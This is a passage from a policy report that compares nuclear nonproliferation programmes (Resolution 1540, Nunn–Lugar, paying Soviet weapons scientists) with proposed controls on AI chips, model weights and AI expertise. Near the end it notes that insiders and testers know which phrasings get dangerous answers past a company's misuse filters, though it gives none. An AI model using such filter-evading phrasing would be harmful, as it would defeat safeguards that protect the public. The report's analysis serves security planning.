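Still, the resolution probably made some difference. It applied to countries outside the treaties. It also gave officials a binding text to show to a reluctant finance ministry, which is partly why the British argued for Chapter VII in 2004. The Costa Rican plan would presumably not exist in its present form without the resolution, since its stated purpose is to implement it. I suspect the resolution sped up the passage of laws that many states would eventually have adopted, but did much less for physical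 controls, where the obstacle is usually money and staff.

### What the absence of an attack can prove

No nuclear terrorism has occurred in the 22 years since the Council adopted the resolution, but a simple calculation shows that we can infer little from this.

Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1% a year without the resolution and 0.5% a year if the resolution works. The probability of 22 years without an attack is then about 80% if the resolution does nothing (0.99 multiplied by itself 22 times) and about 90% if it works. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after 22 years without an attack, raise the probability that the resolution works only from 50% to about 53%.

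The result depends on how likely an attack was without the resolution. If the chance would have been 10% a year without it and 5% with it, the probability of no attack over the whole period would have been about 10% and 32% respectively, and the same person should become about 77% confident that the resolution worked. The absence of an attack is therefore good evidence for the resolution only if one already believes that an attack was quite likely. Even then, some of the credit would belong to the other regimes and the intelligence services.

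Resolution 1540 has not prevented non-state actors from using chemical weapons. Investigators from the UN and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that Islamic State used sulphur mustard in Syria in 2015 and 2016. Islamic State held territory there at the time, and the Syrian government could not enforce its laws in that territory. The resolution relies on governments to control their own territory, so it offers little protection where they have lost that control.

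Thefts and seizures would be more informative than attacks because they are more frequent. But they are ambiguous, since a rise in seizures can mean more smuggling or better policing.

### What the record predicts for an AI mandate

A universal AI security mandate would bind all states to keep AI chips or model weights from non-state actors. If the Security Council adopted one modeled on Resolution 1540, states would probably comply on paper first. Most governments would report within a few years, many would name a contact, and a large number would pass a law against stealing weights or diverting chips. Protection in practice would come later and in fewer places. Under Resolution 1540, the figures after 18 years were still 77% for compliance on paper and 40% for protection in practice.

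One reason to expect better with AI is that some of the richest companies in the world would be responsible for most of the security that poor states cannot afford. A developer that keeps its weights private also has its own motive to protect them, because it loses money if a rival steals them. But that motive doesn't justify spending more on security than a theft would cost the company, and the harm a terrorist could do with the model falls on other people. The motive is weaker still for chips, because a dealer who sells to a smuggler still gets paid. Governments would have to make up for this with inspections and penalties, the area where states have done worst under Resolution 1540.

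The slow pace is a more serious problem. A rise of about 6% between two reviews six years apart may be tolerable for plutonium, which is as dangerous now as it was in 1950, but chip makers release a new generation every year or two, and open-weight models follow closed ones within months. A guide that took 14 years, like the one on export controls, would describe chips that data centres had stopped using years earlier. An AI mandate would need a list of controlled items and someone with the authority to change it quickly.

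It would also need a different way of counting, because the averages in the 2022 review appear to treat every state alike, while the materials are very unevenly spread. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the nine nuclear-armed states, out of 193 UN members, own about 97% of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. If all nine went from having no measures on record to having every one, the world average would rise by less than five percentage points, even though nearly all the material would have gone from unprotected to protected. The average could also rise by twenty points through new laws in countries that have never held any of these materials.

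AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models also belong to a small number of owners, so an average over 193 countries would be just as misleading for them. A better measure would be the share of the world's advanced chips, or of the leading closed models, protected by independently verified controls. A few governments could raise that share substantially by regulating a few dozen companies, without waiting for the other 180 or so countries.

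This weakens the case for a universal mandate but does not remove it. Smugglers choose routes through countries with weak customs, so a state that owns no AI chips can still matter as a transit point. For chips, the most relevant line in the table is therefore border and export controls, at 51%, and the five ASEAN members without an export-control law matter more than their own stocks would suggest. A thief who has copied a model's weights can run them in any country with enough chips, so the weak link for weights could be anywhere.

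If the committee overseeing AI controls copied the 1540 Committee, any one member could hold up its work programme or stop its experts from travelling. The United States and China already disagree over export controls in the 1540 Committee, where the goods are mostly of interest to weapons-makers, and American controls on AI chips are aimed largely at China itself. In August 2025 Russia told the Council that bringing digital development and information security into the 1540 Committee's work was unacceptable, so it is doubtful that the existing committee could take on AI without a new Council decision.

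## Nunn–Lugar: securing Soviet weapons and materials

Resolution 1540 obliges every state to guard its materials but does not provide the money. The United States could not order the Soviet successor states to secure or destroy their weapons and materials, so under the Nunn–Lugar programme, which began more than twelve years before the resolution, it offered to pay. Specialists call this approach cooperative threat reduction. One state pays to secure or destroy another state's weapons and materials and helps with the work, with that state's consent.

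### The danger in 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed within days, but by the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in four countries. Russia had the most, but Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had enough on their soil to rank third, fourth and eighth in the world, although they did not control the launch systems.

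The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material mainly by controlling people, with closed cities, informers and sealed borders, and it kept poor records of how much material it had. When the police state weakened and the economy collapsed, the people with access to the material were suddenly poor. The American embassy reported in a July 1994 cable, now declassified, that staff at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay (National Security Archive, 2014). The cable's writer claimed only that thefts were now more likely. In 1993, Russia's atomic energy minister had revealed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, far more than American analysts had thought.

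### The Act

Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, attached their proposal for securing Soviet weapons to a bill on transferring tanks within NATO. The Senate passed the proposal 86 to 8, and it became Title II of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which took effect that December. Congress named three dangers: the weapons might end up under unsafe or unstable control; someone might seize, steal or sell them; and weapons or know-how might spread abroad.

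The sum was up to $400 million, and none of it was new money. The president could move it from other parts of the Pentagon's budget, provided that he took nothing essential to military readiness. Before any aid went out, he had to certify that the recipient was committed to six things:

- investing substantially in the work itself;
- forgoing excessive military modernisation and the replacement of the destroyed weapons;
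- keeping material from dismantled warheads out of new ones;
- helping Americans to verify the destruction;
- complying with arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights.

The word "committed" allowed the president to certify a promise before it was carried out. Congress also wanted the work to use American technology and technicians where feasible, and told the president to encourage recipients to repay the cost in oil or minerals. The preference for American technology and technicians shaped the whole programme. It helped keep the funding popular in Washington but later became a grievance in Moscow.

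Little happened at first. *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, a July 1992 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that agencies had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects, and that a shortage of funds was not the problem. The two governments still had to agree on terms.

### Umbrella agreements, contractors and audits

In June 1992 Washington and Moscow signed a general treaty-like document that officials called the umbrella agreement. By the end of 1993 the other three states had signed similar ones. The terms dealt with the practical reasons why an American company might refuse to dismantle missiles in Siberia:

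- **Liability.** Russia gave up its own claims against the United States and its contractors for accidents during the work, and agreed to deal with claims that others brought.
- **Taxes.** Russia could not tax the aid or charge customs duties on the equipment.
- **Audits.** American officials could inspect how the recipients used what they had received.

Under this umbrella agreement, the Pentagon signed a narrower one with the responsible ministry for each type of work, such as cutting up bombers. It then usually hired an American firm, which took on local subcontractors. The recipients got cranes, training and finished work but very little cash, which limited the opportunities for corruption.

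The arrangement did not protect American money if Russia changed its plans. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant in Siberia to neutralise fuel from scrapped missiles, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel to launch commercial satellites. The Pentagon's inspector general found that US officials had assumed Russia would deliver the fuel and had never obtained a binding commitment.

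### What the programme destroyed

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs the Pentagon's part of the programme, published the last full official count, the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), before the agreement with Russia lapsed. The scorecard's starting figures are the stocks held in the former Soviet Union and Albania in about 1994.

| Item | Stock in about 1994 | Done by 31 May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
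|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Chemical agent destroyed (tonnes) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 |

The agency reported deactivating 82% of the warheads it had targeted, which was 57% of the original stock. To deactivate a warhead, crews took it off its missile and sent it, still intact, to a Russian site for storage and eventual dismantling, which Americans did not observe. The programme accounted for the destruction of about a tenth of the declared chemical agent, mostly at a plant it helped build at Shchuch'ye in the Urals. Russia destroyed the rest by 2017, largely with its own money and some help from other countries.

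Some of this would have happened anyway, because the START treaty of 1991 required deep cuts in Soviet missiles and bombers. The programme helped the successor states make those cuts sooner than their own budgets would have allowed. A terrorist also could not have done much with a silo or a submarine. Most of the table measures disarmament by a former enemy, which is why William Perry, defence secretary under President Clinton, called the programme "defense by other means" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, 2015).

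The less prominent entries matter more for keeping weapons from non-state actors. By May 2013 the Pentagon had paid for better security at all 24 nuclear weapons storage sites it had targeted, and for 616 train shipments of warheads to safer places or dismantling plants. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also says it replaced the paper inventory of warheads with an electronic one.

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all their warheads, the outcome that Nunn–Lugar's admirers cite most. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and the other two countries in 1996. American money paid for much of the transport and demolition, and Lugar told Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, in November 1992 that $100–200 million would be available for destroying silos and missiles. Ukraine also wanted security assurances and compensation in reactor fuel, and held out for them until 1994. William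 Courtney, then the American ambassador to Kazakhstan, recalls in The National Interest's *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire* that Kazakh leaders believed they had to give up the weapons to get Western investment in their oil.

### Locks, ledgers and 500 tonnes of uranium

While the Pentagon dealt mainly with weapons, the Department of Energy worked on the fissile material. Its teams went to Russian laboratories, naval sites and fuel plants and usually started with cheap fixes, such as bricking up windows and fitting stronger doors. They later installed cameras, alarms and radiation detectors at the gates to stop workers from walking out with uranium. Material accounting took the most work. Staff had to measure the contents of each container and enter them in a computer system, at plants whose managers had previously reported production totals.

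The largest single reduction in bomb material came through trade. Under a 1993 deal, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its dismantled warheads into power-station fuel and sell it to the United States over 20 years. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. The total equals about 40% of the highly enriched uranium that the International Panel on Fissile Materials believes remains in the world today. American power companies bought the fuel, so according to the National Security Archive the scheme had no net cost to the taxpayer, and Russia earned billions of dollars. Even so, when the parties signed the contract in January 1994, the Russian atomic energy minister complained that America was exploiting Russia's weakness.

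### Project Sapphire, step by step

The programme made its reputation with a 1994 operation in Kazakhstan. The Soviet navy had ordered uranium fuel for a class of fast submarines from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the eastern city of Ust-Kamenogorsk. When the submarine project ended, about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium remained at the plant, behind a door with an old padlock.

1. **The offer.** In September 1993 the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, quietly approached Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy. In December he passed on a note giving the enrichment, 90%, and the amount. Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, says that this was enough for 20 bombs, yet Washington did nothing for another month.
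2. **The check.** Nazarbayev gave permission for an inspection during a visit to Washington in February 1994. In March Weber and an American engineer saw the uranium and took samples, which confirmed the note.
3. **The choice.** Officials considered leaving the uranium where it was and guarding it better. They rejected this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), because Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep, so America would have had to pay indefinitely and would still have doubted the security.
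4. **The neighbours.** Some in Washington wanted Russia to take the uranium back. Russian officials first denied that it existed and then declined it, and one junior official asked for a share of the proceeds. President Yeltsin assured Nazarbayev by telephone that Russia would not interfere.
5. **The packing.** Three C-5 transport planes brought a team of 31 and its equipment in October. The team worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November, and moved the material from 1,032 assorted containers into 448 shipping drums. With the other metals and residues mixed in, it weighed about 2,200 kg.
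6. **The flight.** Bad weather, mechanical trouble and outdated forecasts delayed the planes. Kazakh security forces escorted the trucks to the airport over black ice, and workers cleared the runway with a jet engine mounted on a lorry. One plane left on 20 November with half the uranium, and two more left the next day.
7. **The end.** The planes flew to Delaware without landing on the way, and trucks took the drums to Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Technicians there later diluted the uranium for use in civilian reactors.

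The final tally was 581 kg, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. The American government has never confirmed what it paid. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* puts the payment in the tens of millions of dollars, and part of it came as medical aid and equipment.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, once secret, is less flattering than popular accounts of the operation. It praises the technicians' skill but criticizes them for discussing classified matters where strangers in the hotel could hear and for calling home on the local telephone network. A hostile plant employee led two of them into a building where uranium and beryllium were burning. The operation worked because nobody tried to stop it. Fourteen months passed between Mette's approach and the flights.

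The removal depended on several conditions holding at once. Kazakhstan's government had already decided against nuclear weapons, had no use for the uranium, and came forward on its own. Moscow might have claimed the material but had lost track of it. Most importantly, the uranium could be flown out of the country. Kazakhstan and the United States have since removed or diluted another 210 kg, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*.

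### Access and upkeep

In Russia, which kept its weapons, the work was harder. American auditors came back to the same two problems for years.

Restricted access to Russian sites slowed the work. The GAO found that by early 2001 the Department of Energy had installed complete or partial security systems for about a third of the roughly 600 tonnes of Russian weapons-usable material outside warheads. Several hundred tonnes at the most sensitive sites still lacked them because Russian officials, fearing that visitors would learn military secrets, would not let the department into the buildings. Progress was therefore slowest at some of the sites with the most material, while smaller civilian institutes, which had fewer secrets, let the teams in early.

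The other was upkeep, since cameras need spare parts and ledgers need someone to fill them in. Congress had set a deadline of 1 January 2013 for Russia to take over the costs, but the GAO warned in 2007 that it was uncertain whether Russia would sustain the upgrades in the long term. Nobody outside Russia can now say with confidence whether it has.

### How cooperation with Russia ended

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the umbrella agreement on the old terms. Oil revenue had refilled its treasury, so it no longer needed the money as it had in 1992, and its officials disliked the broad liability protection and intrusive inspections that came with it. The agreement expired in June 2013, and a narrower one that excluded the Pentagon's projects replaced it.

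Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 damaged the cooperation that remained. According to American press reports in January 2015, Russia ended a number of the Energy Department's projects as well in late 2014. After the annexation but before these reports, the Arms Control Association doubted that Moscow would be willing and able to maintain all the American-funded systems, and noted that Congress had become much less willing to send money to Russia.

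Perry and Brown (2016), in *A Call for Russia and the U.S. to Cooperate in Protecting Against Nuclear Terrorism*, argued that Moscow and St Petersburg were at as much risk as Washington and New York, and called for a joint working group. They were surely right about the risk, but both governments had also known about it in 2012, and that had not been enough to keep the inspectors in Russia.

### What the programme does now

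Over its first 20 years, the programme and related projects in the Energy and State Departments received more than $13 billion for work in the former Soviet states, according to Woolf's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). Global spending fell from about $1.65 billion in 2013 to $1.25 billion in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Pentagon's own share has shrunk more. The administration asked for $519 million for 2013, and in the first half of the 2020s the programme received roughly $350 million a year. It has also expanded beyond the former Soviet Union, first in 2004 to destroy Albania's chemical weapons and later to help destroy chemical agent from Libya and Syria. Laboratories and disease surveillance made up nearly 60% of the Pentagon's 2016 request for the programme. Other branches have paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research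 and have trained customs officers.

### Is it a precedent for China's AI chips?

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its parallel between Nunn–Lugar and China's chips on shared self-interest. That reasoning is sound as far as motives go, since a Chinese official has good reason to fear a terrorist with a capable AI model. But Nunn–Lugar also relied on money and access, which would be much harder to reproduce with China.

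Former Soviet states accepted American help in 1992 because they were poor. Russia's guards were going unpaid, and Kazakhstan could not afford to protect its uranium. China's large technology companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and can pay for locks and guards. An American offer of a few hundred million dollars would buy nothing that Beijing cannot buy for itself. In this respect China resembles Russia in 2013, which sent the Americans home when it could pay for the work itself.

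Consent is at least as large an obstacle. Gorbachev asked for Western help, and Mette went to the embassy. China has made no comparable request about its chips, and Washington is trying to keep the best chips out of the country. An American who asked for a list of their locations would look like an export-control officer searching for smuggled goods. The same paper gives Beijing another reason for suspicion, because it describes cyberattacks on data centres and, in extreme cases, physical strikes as ways for one great power to stop another's AI project. Its proponents reply that openness would make such attacks less likely, because a state could show that a site was harmless. That may be true, but Russia kept American teams out of its most sensitive buildings when relations were much better.

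The shared interest is also weaker for chips than it was for uranium. One theft of uranium could supply enough material for a bomb, but a few dozen stolen chips will not train a leading model. They might be enough to run one, though the danger would then come mainly from the model's weights. The strength of the shared interest therefore depends largely on how many chips a group needs and whether that number falls.

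Private ownership also changes the task. Nunn–Lugar dealt with ministries and state-owned plants. Many of China's AI chips belong to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, so Beijing would have to regulate them, and no foreign government could sign a contract for that. Chips are more likely to leak through a dealer who sells to a smuggler, which better fences around data centres would not prevent. Customs officers and checks on buyers do help, and the American government already pays to train other countries' customs services.

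Nunn–Lugar's most complete successes, in Kazakhstan and in the uranium purchase, also came from removing material that its owners were glad to give up, whereas China wants more chips. The nearest equivalent would be to collect obsolete chips, which owners might otherwise sell cheaply to anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes verified decommissioning for them. Such a scheme could work without either country inspecting the other's newest data centres, so Beijing may find it the easiest part of the precedent to accept.

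The programme is a better model for countries that own some advanced chips, or lie on a smuggling route, and lack either the money or the expertise to control them. Plausible candidates for such help are the South-East Asian countries that still have no export-control law, public universities in poorer countries with small clusters of chips, and newcomers such as Armenia, where developers announced a large AI data centre in 2025. The Gulf states do not fit, because they can pay for their own security. They want chips from Washington, so export licences give America more influence there than grants would.

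These are guesses based on circumstances, since none of these governments appears to have asked for such help. Kazakhstan may be the most natural place to start. It opened a state supercomputer with Nvidia chips in 2025, has worked with American threat-reduction teams for three decades, and recently offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same Ulba plant.

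## Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay in civilian work

From the early 1990s, Western governments paid tens of thousands of people in the former Soviet Union to do civilian research. The aim was to remove weapons scientists' reasons for selling their knowledge, which could not be shipped away like the uranium that American planes carried out of Kazakhstan.

### The fear and the known cases

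State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) mentions monthly salaries of $7 and even 20 cents, and some scientists received nothing. Western officials worried that these scientists would go to work for Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group.

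Anyone hiring a Soviet weapons scientist would have been paying largely for tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. A reader may learn the right bacterium from a textbook, but not how to recognise a bad batch. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but nobody fell ill when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, because it had used a strain meant for animal vaccines. Someone who had worked in a Soviet anthrax plant would probably have noticed that the strain was wrong.

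Some of the recorded approaches came from the scientists themselves. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. He made a similar offer in 1993 to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian region. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he received no reply. In 1998 press reports described Iranian recruiters approaching staff at former biological weapons institutes. That July the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Parrish and Robinson (2000) call such cases "brain drain through training", because the expert never has to leave home.

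Almost all of these customers were governments. The best-known contact with a terrorist group took place outside the former Soviet Union. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, neither of them a weapons designer, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in 2001.

*Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) concluded that few Russian weapons specialists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Schweitzer had been the first director of the Moscow science centre, so he had some interest in a good result, and a successful sale might have stayed secret. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the agency behind much of the Soviet germ weapons programme, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knows how many went to countries that wanted such weapons. A study from National Academies Press points out that it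 would not take many. One or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious harm, and a scientist can pass on knowledge during a trip abroad or over the internet.

### How the money reached the scientists

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow grew out of an agreement of November 1992. A sister centre in Kyiv did the same work in Ukraine. The Moscow centre and its successor have provided more than $1.6 billion and worked with over 80,000 experts at more than 800 institutes, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheet*.

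A governing board of officials from the member states, including Russia, approved every project. The centre then paid the scientists directly and free of tax, so that neither a ministry nor an institute director handled their pay. Its staff audited the projects and visited the laboratories. The rules allowed scientists without a weapons background to take part, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

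In 1994 the US Department of Energy started a programme of its own, called Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. It was meant to top up scientists' salaries at first and to create lasting private-sector jobs for them later. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes how a typical project worked:

1. An American national laboratory drafted a proposal with a Russian or Ukrainian institute. The laboratory listed the people who would take part and marked each as having direct weapons experience, indirect experience or none.
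2. An American company joined as a partner and matched the government's contribution in cash or in kind.
3. A board of the national laboratories reviewed the proposal, followed by the Energy Department, the State Department and other agencies.
4. Once the work began, each participant declared his or her own weapons experience on a payment form. The director of the institute certified the declaration, and then the ministry above the institute did.
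5. The Moscow centre, the Kyiv centre or an American foundation paid the money into the participant's personal bank account.

The Energy Department counted as many as ten stages of review of the participants' backgrounds, but almost none of the reviewers had independent information. The Russian government refused to hand over scientists' résumés, and three officials at American laboratories told the auditors that Russian law forbade them even to ask people about their past. In a project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, the department reviewed the backgrounds of 18 people, but 24 people eventually received money, and only five of those had been on the original list.

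The checks also slowed the programme. Scientists told the auditors that they regularly waited between three months and a year for their pay, although the programme was supposed to keep them out of financial trouble. In September 2007 the department was holding about $30 million in unspent funds, more than Congress had given the programme for that year.

### Who received it

By April 2007 the Energy Department claimed to have supported over 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO examined 207 of the programme's 929 projects and could assemble full payment records for 97. Of the 6,453 people on those 97 projects, 3,472, or 54%, claimed no weapons experience. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The department's guidance required at least 60% of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Nearly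 a thousand participants were born in 1970 or later, too young to have done much for the Soviet programmes.

The 54% may be too high or too low. The auditors picked their sample by judgement rather than at random, and could analyse only projects with complete records. Some participants may have hidden a weapons background from a foreign government, while others may have invented one, since it made them more attractive to the programme and nobody could check. The figure does show that the department did not know how many weapons scientists it was paying.

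Its claim to have created 2,790 lasting jobs was no better supported. At one institute credited with 350 jobs, officials told the auditors that only 160 people had been employed, most of them part-time. The department rejected GAO's advice to reassess whether the programme was still needed, saying it had already done so.

Even perfect records would have shown only who got the money. Its effects have to be judged separately: whether scientists stayed in research, whether they stayed in their home countries, and whether they stayed away from weapons work. A grant can achieve the first without the other two.

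### Keeping people in science

The best evidence comes from a programme unrelated to weapons. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union, and his foundation soon offered basic researchers $500 in cash, about a year's salary. Over 26,000 people received the money, at a total cost of about $13 million. Applicants needed to have published at least three papers in approved journals between 1988 and the announcement of the grants in 1993.

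This rule gave Ganguli something close to an experiment. Suppose two physicists in Moscow each published two papers in 1992. One published the paper before those in 1988 and the other in 1987. They are probably very similar, but only the first could get the grant. If scientists who barely qualified did better afterwards than those who barely missed out, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

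Many eligible scientists never applied, so those who just qualified were only about 15 percentage points more likely to get a grant than those who just missed. Ganguli scaled up the difference in outcomes between the two groups to find the effect of a grant on someone who received it. She counted scientists as still in science if they published at least one paper between 1998 and 2002, and estimates that a grant raised the chance of this by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. The grant also more than doubled the number of papers published by scientists near the eligibility line.

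A 40-point effect on recipients corresponds to a difference of only about six points between everyone just inside the eligibility line and everyone just outside it, so a small error in the six-point figure would mean a large error in the 40-point one. But Ganguli also tested a false cut-off, at a point where everyone had been eligible, and found no jump there. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), reaches the same main conclusions. A small sum paid quickly to people with almost no other income probably kept many of them in research.

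The grant affected whether scientists outside Moscow stayed in science, but it made no measurable difference in the capital, where they had more ways to earn a living.

### Keeping people at home

Ganguli found no overall effect on emigration. Among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, the grant cut emigration by 32 points, perhaps because embassies and international flights already made leaving easier there. A larger grant of $1,000 to a leading scientist's team seems to have made it easier for the leader to emigrate, probably by keeping the research going until a job abroad came up.

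Emigration is a poor measure of danger. A germ weapons expert who moved to a university in Boston was probably less of a risk than one who stayed behind without pay, and the Iranian students in St Petersburg were learning from people who had not emigrated.

### Keeping people from weapons work

The main evidence on this question is *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), for which Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not. Ball said in a 2004 talk that the grants "work".

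A gap of 13 points between two groups of about 300 people is too large to be a fluke of sampling. There are still several reasons to doubt that the grants caused all of it:

- Nobody handed out the grants at random. Scientists who win Western grants tend to have Western contacts and good prospects, and might have been less tempted by Iran in any case. Applicants whom the donors had turned down would be a fairer comparison, but the 25% also includes people who never applied.
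- The question was hypothetical. Far more people will say that they would consider a job than will take it.
- The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed the people who had built Russia's nuclear weapons.
- The State Department paid for the survey as part of the programme that funded the science centres, whose effect the survey was supposed to judge.

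*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the survey's conference paper, also reports that grants from Russian sources did not make scientists less willing to go. Contact with Western colleagues may have done more good than the money, or the winners of Western grants may have been different from the start. Either way, the finding counts against the simple idea that a scientist with enough income will not be tempted.

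The survey also asked about states. Its results don't show whether a scientist who would move to Tehran for a laboratory and a salary would also work for a terrorist group, which can offer neither a career nor safety. Presumably far fewer scientists would do that.

Some of the money ended up supporting weapons work. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors contacted said the American money had helped them recruit and retain younger staff. An earlier GAO review had found that some of the scientists being paid were still assisting weapons programmes in Russia and other countries, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. One critic, quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011), thought the aid's support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good it did.

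That is a fair complaint from anyone worried about Russia's arsenal. It matters less for keeping weapons from non-state actors, because a scientist with a regular salary in a guarded Russian laboratory has little reason to look for a terrorist customer. Help to weapons programmes in other countries is harder to excuse, since the donors were paying to prevent exactly that.

### Russia leaves the Moscow centre

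Russian spokesmen began saying around 2006 that the work of redirecting weapons scientists was complete, as Schweitzer (2012) recalls. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw Russia from the centre. His office gave six months' notice, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*, but Russia took almost five years to leave.

Russian officials had several reasons. Most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died, and the state was funding science again. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* adds that officials had long resented the centre's tax-free status and feared that foreigners were using it for espionage. Much the same combination of recovered wealth and suspicion ended the Pentagon's work in Russia in 2013.

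ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* records that the Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. By then Russia had received about $1.5 billion through the centre. A new agreement, which took effect in December 2017, widened the centre's task to preventing the spread of weapons knowledge and materials worldwide. It now does more training and emergency planning, including a project on medical preparedness in South-East Asia. Russia has accused both centres of taking part in a biological weapons programme. The ISTC denies this and says Russian officials approved the projects that Russia now criticises.

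The Kyiv centre has lost its most important backer. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), that directs the United States to leave 66 bodies. The White House list includes the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine but not the centre in Astana.

### Who has knowledge that a group could not get elsewhere

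An AI version of these programmes would first have to identify whose knowledge is dangerous, which GAO found the Energy Department unable to do. A group with bad intentions can already read published research and download open-weight models. An expert would matter only if they knew something these sources leave out and the group had the chips to use that knowledge.

| Knowledge | Who has it | Could a small group use it? |
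|---|---|---|
| How to train a leading model from scratch | Researchers at a few companies | Not without thousands of chips |
| How to adapt an open-weight model to a new purpose | A very large number of people | Yes, but it needs no insider |
| How to run a stolen model efficiently | Engineers who operate the company's models | Yes, if it has enough chips |
| Where a company's filters against misuse fail | Safety and security staff, and outside testers | Yes, until the company closes the gap |

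The last row is the easiest to overlook. The most famous researchers mostly know things a criminal gang could not use, but a far less senior employee might know which phrasing gets a dangerous answer past the filter. A customer with an ordinary account could use that phrasing the same day.

The chip limit is also weaker than the first row suggests. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models of 2024 using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips provide. A defector with a small cluster could therefore invent improvements. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher expects rogue academics and researchers with few resources to progress slowly, if at all.

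AI may also make dangerous skills less dependent on the people who have them. A model that could guide a novice through laboratory work would provide some of the tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Governments would then need to guard the model file, and paying human experts would not protect it.

### How the position differs from 1992

The clearest difference between Soviet weapons scientists and AI researchers is pay. Leading AI companies pay researchers some of the highest salaries in any profession, so a government grant would make little difference to them, and few criminal groups could outbid their employers. A researcher who helped such a group would more likely be acting from conviction, resentment or fear, which the programmes for Soviet scientists did little to address.

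Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter for advanced AI development. His range runs from thousands, if one counts only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if one counts every software engineer. The ISTC alone has worked with more than 80,000 experts, a number similar to or larger than his estimate.

Tens of thousands of Soviet military scientists worked in closed cities, and few could travel abroad. AI researchers, by contrast, routinely change companies and countries, and they take much of their knowledge with them. But that knowledge becomes outdated faster. A bomb design from 1992 would still work, while a weakness in a filter may last only weeks, and details of a training method lose most of their value once open-weight developers catch up.

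The Soviet surveys cannot show how many AI staff would accept an offer from criminals or extremists. A confidential survey like Ball and Gerber's would be a cheap way to find out, as long as its questions covered such groups as well as foreign governments. It should also include the contractors who test the filters, since they usually earn much less than the researchers.

### Redirection, vetting, exit duties and visas

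For now, redirection has little to offer, because it works by relieving poverty and the people with the most sensitive AI knowledge are not poor. That could change suddenly if governments agreed to halt advanced AI research. Scher guesses that such a ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, which would leave thousands of people with rare skills and no lawful way to use them fully. They would still be better off than the Soviet germ weapons experts, because they could write ordinary software, whereas American intelligence officials worried that the Soviet experts' skills had no civilian counterpart. But any such treaty should include a fund for the people it puts out of work, and the Soros grants suggest that the money should be paid within months and with few questions asked.

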